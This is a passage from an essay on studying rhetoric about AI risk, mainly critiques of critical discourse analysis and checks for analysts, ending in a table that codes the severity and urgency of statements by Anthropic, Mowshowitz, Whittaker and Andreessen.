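The evidence is further still from proving that AI will cause extinction. For that, the acceleration would have to continue until AI far surpassed people, the resulting systems would have to act in ways that threaten human survival, and people would have to fail to stop them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own opinion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Yet she forecasts superintelligence within a year only if the acceleration compounds. In its *Review of the "Risks from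 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The acceleration makes one step towards catastrophe more likely, and how much that should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction depends on how likely the other steps are.

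Older studies of rhetoric need rereading in light of newer evidence. In 2024 an analyst could reasonably have classed a sentence about AI speeding up AI research as speculation. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was helping to build its successors, and METR soon measured this happening. The new evidence doesn't make every earlier warning well founded, because a speaker can guess correctly for poor reasons. Coders should judge a statement by the evidence available when it was made, and separately record whether it turned out to be true.

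### What linguists say against CDA

Linguists accused critical discourse analysis (CDA) of political bias long before anyone applied it to AI companies. In *Whorf's Children*, Stubbs (1997) thinks many of its observations are correct but finds the evidence weak. He says analysts often study short fragments without showing that these are typical, and seldom compare them with other texts. They claim that language shapes how people think, but often infer what people think from that same language, which is circular. Stubbs wants evidence from outside the text about what people believe and do.

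He also quotes harsher critics. Henry Widdowson wrote that in a book by Norman Fairclough, a founder of CDA, "interpretation in support of belief takes precedence over analysis in support of theory". Two sociologists, Sharrock and Anderson, complained that critical linguists "look in the wrong place for something, then complain that they can't find it". An analyst who claimed that the 22-word extinction statement conceals copyright disputes would be making this mistake. Michael Toolan, another linguist, wanted CDA to offer stronger evidence and to say how the texts it criticises should change.

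Defenders of CDA have several replies. Teun van Dijk, in *Critical Discourse Analysis*, openly describes it as research by people who take a position and want to challenge social inequality. This tells readers which way an analyst may lean, but it justifies the choice of subject better than it justifies the findings. Fairclough and others also say that nobody can read ideology off a text mechanically, since an agentless passive may hide someone's responsibility or merely shorten a sentence. Stubbs answers that analysts must then be supplying the ideology from their own unexplained knowledge.

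A third reply is that bad studies don't discredit the whole approach. Breeze (2011), in *Critical Discourse Analysis and Its Critics*, discusses the ethnographer Martyn Hammersley's charge that CDA takes its philosophical foundations for granted. She thinks this is true of many studies but doesn't rule out a better-grounded version of CDA. Haig, in *Some Observations on the Critique of Critical Discourse Analysis*, supports Fairclough's school but agrees with Hammersley that its members seldom discuss what makes a finding valid. He notes that Fairclough admits a right-wing CDA is possible. If so, an analyst can't use the method alone to determine which side is right about AI.

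### Checks an analyst can use

The best answer to most of these criticisms is to design a study that could prove its author wrong. Haig borrows from the British Sociological Association ten questions for evaluating research, including whether a study discusses the evidence against its argument and whether it separates data from interpretation. Four checks seem especially useful for studying developers' warnings.

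An analyst should apply the same codebook to developers, to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and to critics of talk about existential risk. If all three groups use urgent language equally often, urgency isn't peculiar to developers.

Coders should also work without knowing who is speaking. The analyst can replace "Anthropic" with "the company" and "Claude" with "the model", but some texts are still recognisable. Coders can therefore guess the speaker after labelling each passage, and the analyst can check whether they label passages more harshly when they guess correctly.

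Before coding the texts, the analyst should write down what would count against the thesis. Someone who believes that Anthropic exaggerates its models' power might choose which of the company's reports to examine and agree that understatements in them would weaken that belief.

Finally, the analyst should publish passages that don't fit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

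This counts against the claim that Anthropic always makes its models sound as powerful as possible. But it doesn't show that the company is modest, because Anthropic may have had a reason to keep the figure below two. Cotra explains that the company's safety policy counts a doubling of the pace of progress as "dramatic acceleration" if it is plausibly due to AI.

### The same codes for four speakers

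A small comparison of Anthropic's 2024 call for regulation with three other texts shows what the first check can reveal. One is *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a commentator who fears extinction ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). Another is a conference speech, as quoted by El Louadi, by Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a critic of such fears. The third is Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, which represents the accelerationists.

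| Speaker | Severity | Urgency | Certainty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None in the sentences about the deadline | "Urgently", eighteen months, a window "closing fast" | Doesn't say how likely harm is | Governments should act |
| Mowshowitz | Everyone may die | "We are running out of time" | Death is "likely" if AI advances this fast, but the estimates could be wrong | The companies could stop, or others could stop them |
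| Whittaker | AI is "killing us" | "Already", "today" | No hedge | None in the quotation |
| Andreessen | Slowing AI will cost lives, which he calls a form of murder | None | No hedge | Don't slow down |

Whittaker's passage combines severity and urgency without hedging, whereas Mowshowitz allows that he could be wrong. A coder looking for alarm would flag her words at least as readily as his. Andreessen moves from what AI might cure to the deaths its absence will cause, the same shortcut that Nordmann criticised in debates about ageing. Anthropic's sentences are urgent but use the least frightening language of the four.

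The four passages show that anyone who calls Anthropic's deadline scaremongering but Whittaker's sentence a plain description must be relying on evidence about surveillance, jobs and the behaviour of AI systems, and should cite it. Because the passages were hand-picked, they can't show how any of these groups usually talks.
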